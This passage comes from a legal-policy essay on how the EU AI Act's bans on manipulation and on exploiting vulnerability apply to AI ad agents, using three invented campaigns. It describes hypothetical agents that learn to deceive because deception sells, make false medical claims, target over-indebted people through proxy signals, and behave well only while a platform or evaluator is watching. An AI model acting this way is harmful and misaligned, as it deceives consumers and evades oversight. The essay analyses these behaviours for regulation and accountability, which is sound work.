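Article 5 covers both specialised ad agents and general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that advertisers connect to their ad accounts. Under the Guidelines, a provider must not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that customers are reasonably likely to use for a prohibited practice. The Commission expects providers to adopt "effective and verifiable" safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use and to give customers instructions that cover human oversight.

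For some of the Act's bans, a provider may have to rely mainly on terms and instructions. A company that sells emotion recognition software, for example, may not know whether a customer uses it in a workplace, where the Act generally forbids it. The Commission does not extend this allowance to the manipulation ban. In its example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate and seriously harm people should adopt safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user controls before release.

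The capsule seller's vendor would struggle to meet this standard. Anyone who sells ad agents can foresee that some customers will advertise supplements and that medical claims will sell them. A filter that holds any ad mentioning a disease or a medicine until a person has read it would cost little, and an instruction to "comply with all applicable rules" is a poor substitute for it. The lender's problem is harder to prevent because its ads are true. Its engineers would have to check who sees the ads and whether those people can repay.

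Providers of general-purpose systems may not be able to see how deployers use them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Guidelines. That is a reasonable excuse for the developer of a general assistant, but a much weaker one for a specialised vendor whose servers run every campaign. The Guidelines allow a provider to monitor for misuse in some cases, but not to watch everything its customers do.

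Developers of the underlying models have separate duties. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits developers of the most advanced models to assess four large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these developers must test how a model behaves with tools attached, as well as how it answers single requests. Such tests might reveal a general tendency to manipulate customers, but are unlikely to show what one capsule seller's agent will write.

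### Tests on real people

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, so a developer may try out manipulative techniques on simulated customers. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission says this exemption allows studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli.

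The exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that tests face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must comply fully with the Act unless it uses a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) or the Act's special procedure for real-world tests. That procedure requires participants' informed consent, among other things.

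People who see ads do not give that kind of consent to each experiment. The exemption also ends once the agent is on the market, and an A/B test after that is use of the system. These limits matter because a test can itself do harm. In the earlier arithmetic, the lender's agent made about 40 loans to distressed people to establish that they were cheaper to reach.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

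The AI Act borrows much of its structure from EU product safety law. A provider states what its product is for, assesses the risks, and then sells it. But a campaign agent's behaviour in its sixth week depends on the model, the vendor's instructions, the advertiser's goal, the tools available, and which ads produced sales in the fifth. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" and on foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw", because agents reach goals in ways that nobody programmed.

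Officials have become more confident that the Act covers agents, though some details remain unsettled. In November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The warning matters little for advertising, because the action of moving a budget also carries out a decision, and the definition expressly includes decisions. By April 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was describing agents as covered "mainly" by the rules on general-purpose systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The European Commission's undated answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, goes further, describing the existing definitions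 as sufficient and the bans on manipulation and exploitation as "particularly relevant" to agents, but it also calls the Commission's views "only preliminary".

The objection about intended purpose applies mainly to the high-risk category, which depends on what a system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid that category by how it describes its product. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a mere disclaimer would not be enough where high-risk uses are foreseeable. The objection is weaker against Article 5, whose ban on use also covers unforeseeable misuse, so it does not help a deployer to show that its agent strayed from the stated purpose.

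A company that takes an openly available model, builds an agent around it and connects it to live data is both provider and deployer under the Act, just like the lender, because it has developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use. *Mind The Gap* argues that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down in this case, but the Act allows one company to be both.

The objection is stronger for providers, since they answer for what a system is "reasonably likely" to do. But a vendor only needed to predict that an agent rewarded for subscriptions would sooner or later try medical claims, even if it could not have predicted the sentence about blood-pressure tablets. The experiments in the previous section make it increasingly hard to call that kind of drift unforeseeable. The Guidelines also call for monitoring and updates throughout a system's life, so a clean test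 before launch is not enough.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act applies to agents but fits them badly, partly because knowledge is scattered among many companies. In advertising, the vendor knows how the agent works, the advertiser knows the product, and the platform knows who saw the ads. Each may have too little information to notice the harm. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Most ad agents are not high-risk, so their vendors can lawfully sell them without the detailed logs that would show how an ad for a healthy routine became an ad for a substitute for medicine.

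## Which advertising techniques does the EU ban cover?

A company that supplies or uses an AI ad system breaks Article 5 only if the system influences people in a prohibited way. Point (a) of Article 5(1) concerns the methods a system uses, and point (b) concerns the people it takes advantage of. Each ban has four conditions and applies only to campaigns that meet all four.

| Condition | Point (a): manipulation and deception | Point (b): exploitation of vulnerability |
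|---|---|---|
| Activity | A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| Technique or vulnerability | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour, with no separate test of informed decision |
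| Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same |

The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique or exploitation, the distorted behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of both bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists this link as a fifth condition.

The ban widened during negotiations. The draft of April 2021 banned only subliminal techniques, and its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covered only age and disability. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the first ban and social and economic situation to the second, and the final Act includes both additions. Parliament also wanted to cover people's "known or predicted personality traits", but the final Act leaves these out. The omission matters for advertising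 because software can infer such traits from what people read and click.

The Act defines neither vulnerability nor any of the three kinds of technique. The Commission defines them in its Guidelines, but those definitions do not bind courts. According to another part of the Future of Privacy Forum's series, no authority had announced enforcement of Article 5 by early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, so nobody had tested the definitions in a real case.

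### Subliminal techniques

"Subliminal" usually suggests a message shown too briefly to notice. In 1957, James Vicary reported flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" at 45,699 cinema-goers for 1/3,000 of a second each time. Popcorn sales supposedly rose by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) note that critics have often challenged the experiment's integrity and that later evidence is mixed. In one study, flashing the right answer for 33 milliseconds helped people learn the tricks of a puzzle box. But researchers failed to replicate a famous finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

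EU law already prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. The Commission's examples under the AI Act include similar techniques, such as images flashed during a video, words masked by other sounds and pictures hidden inside other pictures. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI had manipulated anyone in this way. They argue that it could, because software can adjust the length of a flash to each viewer's threshold of perception, try many hidden cues and keep the ones that work. An ad system that generates its own videos could run that search with its ordinary optimisation loop, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

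The Commission's definition is much wider than these examples. It covers techniques that can influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works, or how it affects their decisions and opinions. This closely follows a definition by Bermúdez and colleagues that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman recommended to lawmakers in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). Under the Commission's definition, a technique can be subliminal even if the viewer sees every part of the ad. Two of the Commission's examples are of this broader type. "Misdirection" draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and "temporal manipulation" alters people's sense of time in a way that makes them impatient or dependent.

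Taken literally, the broad definition would cover most targeted advertising. Hardly anyone who sees the invented lender's ad knows that software chose them because of their postcode and an article about rent arrears, so they don't know how they are being influenced. A court is unlikely to read the definition that broadly, because the other two categories would then have little left to cover. The Future of Privacy Forum also expects the reference to people's values and opinions, which it calls "highly subjective", to be difficult to apply.

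Some researchers wanted lawmakers to drop the word "subliminal" because the evidence for subliminal influence was so weak. That seems a poor reason, since a technique that doesn't affect people is unlikely to distort their behaviour or harm them. A better reason is that it is unclear how much the broad definition covers.

### Manipulative techniques

The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. Examples include background sound or imagery that makes people anxious, and a system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages for each individual. A technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, because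 they may still be unable to resist it.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish deception, which feeds false information into a person's reasoning, from manipulation, which interferes with the reasoning itself. They describe five mental shortcuts that AI could exploit, including anchoring, in which the first number people see influences how they judge later ones. A shop's software might learn that a customer buys expensive goods and show them a higher price first. Software can exploit another shortcut, conformity, by recommending whatever most people have bought.

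Advertisers took advantage of cognitive biases long before AI. A crossed-out price uses anchoring, and "our bestseller" appeals to conformity. If taking advantage of a bias were enough to make a technique manipulative, almost every ad would use such a technique, and only the ban's conditions on distortion and harm would keep ordinary advertising lawful.

Scholars have looked for a stricter test. Zhong and colleagues suggest that anyone using such shortcuts should tell people and get their consent. That works for a health app but not for an ad people scroll past in two seconds. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a good sign of manipulation but acknowledge that guilt trips can manipulate people who know what is happening. A countdown that creates false urgency also works even though people can see it.

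*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes the word "purposefully" in the ban to imply "absolute proof of manipulative purpose", and Zhong and colleagues wanted lawmakers to replace it so that developers could not escape the ban by denying such a purpose. The Commission reads the word much less strictly and applies the ban even where a system has learned to manipulate people without any human intending it.

Franklin and colleagues describe a test that could define "purposefully" for software. A system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and benefits from it. The clothing shop's assistant seems to meet this test when it keeps the countdown. It could have used the page without one, it tracks sales, it predicts that the countdown will increase them, and increasing them is its set goal. But it aims at sales, as any honest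 advertiser does. To call the technique manipulative, a regulator would still have to show that the countdown works by undermining free choice.

### Deceptive techniques

Deceptive techniques are easier to identify. The Commission defines them as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their free choice. Its examples include a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam, and a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the evaluation ends. An ad agent that ran mild ads while a platform reviewed its account, then switched to ads with medical claims, would resemble the second example.

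The Commission also recognises that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance, even if the provider does not intend it to. The hypothetical campaign for the capsule seller closely matches this description.

The Commission accepts that a system which incidentally produces false statements may not be using a deceptive technique. This is most likely if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health. The capsule seller might say that this exception applies because its agent made something up, as language models do. But the ad fits the exception badly because it concerns health and, although the first false sentence may have been an accident, the agent kept writing similar ones because they sold capsules.

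The ban could cover ads that mislead without saying anything false. The Commission's definition includes misleading information, and the Commission cites a consumer-law ruling of the EU's Court of Justice to show that accurate information may mislead through its presentation. An ad that puts "money in ten minutes" in large letters and the interest rate in tiny ones could qualify. So *Beyond Accuracy* is probably too pessimistic when it argues that accurate but misleading output is very likely to escape the Act.

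The criticism is more convincing for subtler methods. For example, the chatbots in the book-shopping experiment rarely needed to make false claims. A regulator would have to show that a conversation left a false impression even though each sentence was accurate, which is much harder than pointing to a false claim about a capsule.

Labels help only a little. The Commission says that visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes can reduce the risk of deception, but that labelled content may still violate the ban. For example, readers who are told that AI wrote the capsule ad would still not know whether the capsule works.

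### Why most advertising remains lawful

Under Recital 29 in the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation. This covers only practices "that comply with the applicable law", so an advertiser whose claims break consumer law can't rely on it.

The Commission says that using AI to adapt ads to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative, provided the system does not use one of the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in a harmful way. It also says that authorities should interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines.

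The Guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion". A lawful persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but gives accurate and relevant information, explains what the AI system is for and how it works, and leaves people free to decide. Ideally, both sides benefit. Manipulation usually involves hidden influence and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Informed consent and compliance with data protection law both support classifying a technique as lawful persuasion.

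Treating these features as requirements would disqualify almost every online ad. An ad for a jacket, for example, does not come with an explanation of the auction that placed it. It makes more sense to treat the features as evidence. An advertiser that explains little about its software has a weaker defence, but a regulator must still identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

Barata Mir (2026) points out in *The Use Of Generative Ai In Advertising* that consumer law already applies to deceptive AI ads, and that the European Court of Human Rights protects commercial speech, though less strongly than editorial speech. The paper is mainly about rules for labelling AI-generated content, but its argument also supports a narrow reading of Article 5. If other laws already cover ordinary misleading ads, the AI Act can concentrate on the worst cases. This is a reason for caution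 in applying the ban to borderline persuasion, but not in applying it to invented medical claims.

One of the Commission's examples is in tension with this defence of advertising. In it, an emotion recognition system secretly infers consumers' feelings and offers them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but it calls a system persuasive if it openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support.

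Ordinary ad delivery resembles the manipulative version in that it also targets people, without telling them, when they are likely to buy. It usually does not measure emotion or set the product's price, but it may still target people when they are emotionally vulnerable. *The Perfect Match* (2025) mentions a marketing company that suggested advertising beauty products on Mondays, and cites a 2017 Guardian report that Facebook told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt "insecure" and "worthless". Even without a category called "insecure", an optimiser can detect that certain teenagers buy more skin cream late on Sunday evening.

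The example most clearly covers software built to detect emotions. Extending it to every model that predicts purchases would defeat the protection for advertising. A reasonable middle position is to treat a purchase predictor as manipulative if evidence shows that it succeeds by finding people when their judgment is impaired. Even then, the ban would require significant harm, and overpaying for skin cream by a few euros would be unlikely to qualify.

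### Whose vulnerability counts

The ban on exploitation depends less on what an ad says. The Commission reads "vulnerability" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical weaknesses that affect people's decisions. But the weakness must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A system exploits such a weakness if it objectively uses the weakness in a harmful way.

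Age covers both children under 18 and older people. The Commission's examples include systems that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with expensive medical treatments, unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments. Its example for disability is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. A system does not exploit disabled people merely because they find it difficult to use.

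The third category, people in a specific social or economic situation, is the hardest to define. Recital 29 mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. According to the Commission, a "specific" situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. The situation is normally lasting, but temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness can also count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. If a campaign agent finds that lonely people buy more jackets at two in the morning and uses this to target them, point (b) does not cover the practice, though point (a) might.

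This distinction divides the lender's audience. Someone several months behind on rent may well be over-indebted as the Commission uses the term, but someone who runs short in the last few days before payday and then catches up may not belong to any specific group.

### Proxies that software finds for itself

The lender's agent never receives a list of people in debt. The Commission makes three statements about such cases that are hard to reconcile.

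First, the Commission gives an example very similar to the lender's case. A predictive algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. The Commission treats this as exploitation because it takes advantage of their possible despair and causes them significant financial harm.

Second, a system that inadvertently disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But a provider or deployer does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to take corrective measures.

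Third, point (b) does not apply to targeting based on broad consumer variables, such as someone's phone model, the size of their city or how much they travel. These may give some indication of a person's income, but they do not determine whether the person belongs to a vulnerable group.

The passage on bias is badly drafted. It contrasts inadvertent bias with specific targeting, then refers to effects "due to targeting other proxy characteristics (e.g. postal codes)". Grammatically, this phrase could describe another form of specific targeting or another form of inadvertent bias. Specific targeting is the better reading, because otherwise the passage would conflict with the loan example, which also relies on postal codes.

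Another reason to doubt that the lender can use the exception for bias is that its agent has learned something true about distressed people and uses it to meet its goal. A biased system has usually learned something misleading from poor data. Although nobody designed the pattern, it is the agent's strategy rather than a by-product of some other task.

The lender's best argument is that its engineers never asked the system to target poor borrowers, and the Commission also describes specific targeting as "a deliberate feature of the system's design". Together with the call for narrow interpretation, this gives a court some room to excuse the lender.

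The exclusion for broad variables creates a different problem, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Let $D$ mean that a person is over-indebted and $s$ be a signal such as a postcode. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid s)}{P(\text{not } D \mid s)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(s \mid D)}{P(s \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction shows how much more common the signal is among over-indebted people than among others. Suppose 5% of adults are over-indebted, which gives odds of 1 to 19. If a certain cheap phone is 1.5 times as common among them, knowing that someone owns one raises the probability that they are over-indebted from 5% to about 7%. That fits the Commission's view that very little can be concluded from such variables. If living in a certain postcode is three times as common and reading about rent arrears is twenty times as common, those two signals together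 raise the probability from 5% to 76%.

But ten independent signals as weak as the phone would raise the probability that a person is over-indebted to 75%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5 and all ten together multiply them by about 58. Real signals overlap, so a system would need more than ten, but ad platforms have far more than that. A system could therefore assemble an audience of mostly over-indebted people from variables that the Commission treats as harmless on their own.

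It would therefore be better to judge the audience as a whole than to examine the inputs one at a time. If three quarters of the people who see a loan ad are over-indebted, compared with 5% of the population, it hardly matters whether the software found them through one postcode or forty facts about their phones and holidays. This test fits the Guidelines' definition of exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability, although the Guidelines do not adopt it.

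The same problem can arise with disability. Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, a doctoral thesis on online advertising, describes how a platform's "lookalike" feature, which finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, could reach people with Alzheimer's disease. If people who move a mouse in a certain way click on an ad more often, the software may look for others who move it similarly, and some of them may do so because of the disease. This can happen without anyone at the platform or the advertiser knowing why the audience responds.

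The provision on knowing about bias is of limited help to regulators because it requires awareness, which the lender's manager may not have, and refers to unlawful discrimination. EU equality law protects people on grounds such as age, disability and ethnic origin, but often covers poverty only where it overlaps with one of these grounds. The lender could therefore argue that favouring poor postcodes is distasteful but not unlawful discrimination. Regulators would do better to rely on the loan example, which mentions neither awareness nor discrimination law.

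### Is the list too short?

Several scholars think that limiting point (b) to certain groups misses how modern advertising works. Zardiashvili objected to the original draft, arguing that AI can exploit weaknesses in anyone, not only in recognised groups such as children. The final Act adds social and economic situation but still limits point (b) to certain groups. *The Perfect Match* argues more generally that the law should take account of individual vulnerabilities, including those that digital profiling and personalised marketing create.

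Franklin and colleagues proposed going further than Parliament's reference to personality by protecting all relatively stable psychological traits, whether measured directly or inferred from data. Their examples include suggestibility and "nudgeability", meaning how strongly the presentation of a choice affects a person's decision. An advertiser that targeted the most suggestible 2% of its audience would be exploiting a weakness as real as poverty, but suggestibility is not on the Act's list.

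A Danish case described by Zardiashvili shows the gap in practice. After Meta began to disclose more about ad targeting in 2021, it emerged that payday lenders in Denmark had aimed ads at people interested in gambling. The Danish consumer ombudsman found this to be an aggressive practice under consumer law. To apply point (b) of the AI Act, the authority would also have to connect the interest in gambling to a listed vulnerability, perhaps by showing that it was a proxy for over-indebtedness.

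The Commission says point (a) may apply when a manipulative practice exploits other weaknesses, so suggestible or lonely people may have some protection, but they have less of it. A regulator would have to identify a prohibited technique and show that it appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. Identifying a prohibited technique may be impossible if the ad is plain and true and the only misconduct lies in choosing who sees it.

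There is also a good argument against an unlimited list of vulnerabilities. An ad optimiser always targets people who are more responsive than average, and with enough psychological categories, a regulator could describe any such audience as vulnerable, even shoe lovers, who are in some sense vulnerable to shoe ads. The requirement of significant harm would still protect most shoe sellers, but advertisers of loans, medicines or investments would have little idea which audiences they could lawfully target. A reasonable compromise might be to add only a few traits with a well-established link to harm, such as addiction.

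Zhong and colleagues object instead that a system can harm vulnerable people by overlooking them. Their example is a chatbot that trains autistic people in social skills but uses jokes and metaphors that some of them take literally. They would ban from the market any system designed for a vulnerable group that fails to meet that group's needs. Their proposal would do little about general ad systems, which are not designed for a particular group. If the lender had shown its ad equally to everyone, some distressed people would still have borrowed and suffered, but the agent would not have exploited their distress.

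### Applying the tests to the three campaigns

The clothing shop's countdown is clearly deceptive, because it falsely shows that an offer is about to end. It is probably manipulative too, because it hurries people into a decision. The Commission recognises that these techniques can reinforce each other, since people under pressure are less likely to question false information. Point (b) does not currently apply, because the assistant shows the countdown to every visitor. It could become relevant if the assistant learned that teenagers were the easiest to hurry and moved its budget to them. The shop has little chance of showing that its technique falls outside the ban, but it has a much better chance of arguing that selling someone a 60-euro jacket does not cause enough harm for the ban to apply.

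The capsule seller also meets the technique condition of point (a). Its ad is false, and the defence of advertising does not help a seller who makes medical claims without evidence. Consistent with this, *Reaching the last mile* (2026), a study of chatbots that support patients, concludes that health nudges such as reminders and personalised suggestions are generally lawful if they are transparent and respect patients' autonomy, but that exploiting health-related vulnerabilities can make a chatbot a prohibited system.

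Point (b) is less certain for the capsule. High blood pressure alone would rarely be a disability, which the Commission understands as a long-term impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders full participation in society. Age is a more promising ground, because many people who take blood-pressure tablets are old. But a regulator would need evidence that the agent exploited a weakness connected with age, such as reduced cognitive capacity. Showing that many buyers were over 70 would not be enough.

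The lender's ads are true, so applying point (a) would require arguing that the small print is misleading or that advertising late at night before payday undermines free choice. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is strong. Where both points might apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. Point (a) takes precedence if the technique would work regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities, and point (b) applies if the system targets one of the listed groups. The lender's campaign works because of who sees it, so it belongs under point (b).

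The Commission allows banking systems to use a customer's age or economic situation if they comply with the law and are designed to protect and benefit vulnerable people. An agent that used signs of arrears to offer cheaper loans or longer repayment periods could qualify. The lender may argue that selling credit to people who need money is a legitimate business, but its agent uses those signs to sell expensive loans to people who often can't repay them.

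The loan example refers to "predatory" products, but the Commission does not define the word, and lenders will disagree about whether it applies to theirs. This lender would find it hard to avoid the label if its own records show borrowers taking out a second loan to repay the first.

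## Does anyone have to intend the manipulation?

None of the three invented advertisers asked for a false claim or a distressed audience. If the EU ban applied only to intended manipulation, all three would have a good defence. The first draft of the AI Act did require intent, but the final Act mostly does not.

### From "in order to" to "the objective, or the effect"

The April 2021 draft prohibited AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour, and its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities used the same phrase. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the phrase as requiring intent. A recital in the draft's preamble supported this reading, as it mentioned intention three times.

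Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected companies to easily avoid a ban that requires intent. Few vendors would admit that they meant to manipulate anyone, and a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave customers to configure it for manipulation. Makers of stalkerware, which people use to spy on their partners, already sell it as a way to keep track of children. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also thought the Commission's examples bordered "on the fantastical". In one, AI finds the inaudible sound that best keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe. Anybody who builds that device obviously means to influence the drivers, whereas an ad optimiser can start making false claims that nobody wanted.

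In the final Act, both bans apply where a system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The European Commission says in its Guidelines that a company's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. It gives the example of a chatbot built to encourage healthy living. If the chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even though the provider meant well, unless the provider took appropriate precautions.

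The Commission also reads "objective" broadly, to cover objectives of the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives. The objective need not match the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider offers it for. A regulator could therefore argue that the lender's agent acquired an implicit objective of reaching people in financial distress, though the regulator would rarely need this argument because showing the effect is enough.

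The table shows how the Commission treats intent in each part of the two bans.

| Part of the ban | State of mind or aim required |
|---|---|
| Manipulative technique, point (a) | The technique must be designed to undermine free choice or objectively aim to, but the aim may be the system's own |
| Deceptive technique, point (a) | Either an aim of deceiving people or that effect |
| Exploitation of vulnerability, point (b) | None, if the system objectively makes use of the vulnerability in a harmful way |
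| Distortion of behaviour, both points | Either an objective or an effect |
| Significant harm, both points | No intent, but it matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm |

### What "purposefully" adds

Point (a) covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The word "purposefully" is awkward for the Commission, because it is not obvious why legislators included it if an unintended effect is enough.

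According to the Commission, a technique can "objectively aim" at influencing people even if no person has that aim. Software may learn manipulation from training data with many examples of it. It may also learn that manipulation gets better ratings from the people who give it feedback, as models did in the experiments with simulated users described earlier. The wording of Article 5 gives the Commission's reading some support, because in point (a) the AI system, not a person, "deploys" the technique. Article 99 also includes whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors for setting fines, so the Act as a whole allows for unintended infringements.

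A company could reply that "purposefully" ordinarily refers to a purpose in someone's mind, and that the Commission wants the bans read narrowly. On this view, "or the effect" relaxes only the separate condition about distortion, so someone must still choose a manipulative technique on purpose but need not intend it to change anyone's decision.

This reading is coherent, but it makes the word "effect" nearly redundant, because people rarely choose a manipulative technique deliberately without hoping to influence someone. The ban would then cover roughly the same cases as the 2021 draft, even though legislators replaced the phrase that limited the draft to those cases. The Commission's reading therefore seems better, though a court could still disagree.

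The dispute may matter less for false ads. In English, "purposefully" could describe both "manipulative" and "deceptive", or only "manipulative". The Commission reads it as describing only "manipulative". If the Commission is right, a regulator could treat the capsule ad and the false countdown as deceptive techniques without showing any purpose. The word would then matter mainly for truthful ads that use pressure, such as one that plays on anxiety about health. Point (b) does not contain the word, so the lender cannot use it as a defense there.

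### Is a tactic incidental if the software keeps it because it works?

The Commission does not consider a system to use purposefully manipulative techniques if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. But the Guidelines do not define "incidental", and whether this exception covers an optimiser depends largely on what that word means.

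An ad seller's best argument is that manipulation by an optimiser is always incidental. The clothing shop's assistant does not distinguish false urgency from other sales tactics, and it compares a countdown with a better photograph only by their sales figures. Nobody built it to find countdowns, and it would have dropped this one if a photograph had sold more jackets. A learning system does most things because similar things scored well in the past, so if that alone made a tactic purposeful, the exception would protect very little.

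But "incidental" normally describes a by-product, and the assistant kept the countdown because of its effect on buyers. The seller's argument also conflicts with the Commission's own examples. The Commission says the ban covers a system that manipulates people because this earns it better feedback. Such a system is an optimiser that found a tactic that works, and it would make little sense for the exception that immediately follows to exclude it.

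Since the assistant aims at sales just as an honest advertiser does, something still has to distinguish a manipulative means from an unlucky side effect. A counterfactual definition of intent can do this. A system uses an effect as a means if it would have dropped the tactic without that effect. For an ad optimiser, this can be written as

$$S_{\text{tactic}} > S_{\text{none}} \geq S_{\text{blocked}}$$

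where $S_{\text{tactic}}$ is the sales rate with the tactic, $S_{\text{none}}$ is the rate without it, and $S_{\text{blocked}}$ is the rate when the tactic is present but something prevents its manipulative effect.

The shop sold three jackets per thousand showings of its ad with the countdown and two without. To remove the false urgency, it could keep the timer but tell shoppers that the price will still be 60 euros afterwards. If sales fall back to two, the false urgency produced the whole gain, and the assistant would have had no reason to keep the timer without it. If sales stay at three, perhaps the moving digits drew attention to the "buy" button. The countdown would still be false, but its falsity would be incidental to its success. A result of 2.4 would mean that 60% of the gain came from false urgency. Under the strict definition, the falsity would still be incidental because the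 timer beats the plain page even without the false urgency, but a court might sensibly decide that 60% is enough.

Under this definition, a falsehood can also be incidental, as when an agent writes one false sentence among a hundred ads, and that ad gets 1% of the showings and sells no better than the rest. The capsule seller's agent kept writing medical claims because they sold, which makes them a strategy.

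A seller who persuades a court that the manipulation was incidental can use the exception only if the provider also took suitable precautions, and the capsule seller's vendor seems to have taken very few. The exception mentions only the provider's measures, so it is less clear whether it covers an advertiser who rents a well-designed agent and switches off its filter. However, the Commission elsewhere asks what the provider "or deployer" could have foreseen and prevented, which suggests that the advertiser could not rely on the vendor's precautions.

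The regulator's argument is stronger, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, national authorities will probably start from the Commission's view. For example, *Prohibited practices*, an overview of the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is based on the Commission's Guidelines.

### Judging software by its conduct

The Commission reads the ban as working more like negligence than like an offence that requires intent. Under this reading, a company is responsible for manipulation if it could have foreseen the harm and did too little to prevent it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for a similar approach across the law. They say that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company could escape liability under the many laws that depend on intent by giving an employee's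 work to software.

Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with two methods that courts already use for people and corporations. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a person acting without AI would be liable only if they acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely. In general, replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care. If the capsule seller would be responsible for a medical claim invented by a human copywriter, it should be equally responsible for one invented by its AI agent.

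Ayres and Balkin explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear that a court would misjudge lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to programs, which have no political liberty and do not censor themselves out of fear.

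Liability can still frighten the people who use the programs. A small shop that might be liable for every sentence its AI assistant writes may give up the assistant or run only the blandest ads. This drawback is probably modest in advertising, because a seller usually knows its own product well enough to check a claim, and a standard of reasonable care does not require it to catch every mistake.

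In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the premise that AI lacks the kind of intent the law needs. They argue that legal intent has never simply meant a person's actual mental state. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. American law also enforces contracts that software made without human review, because the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent.

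They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how much initiative it has
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how opaque it is
- where it operates

Broad instructions such as "optimize engagement" or "maximise funded loans" strengthen the case for finding intent because they leave the choice of means to the software. Gervais and Nay would also set a lower threshold for intent in finance, in healthcare, and wherever a system deals with vulnerable people. The lender's and the capsule seller's agents would therefore be easier to treat as acting intentionally than the clothing shop's assistant.

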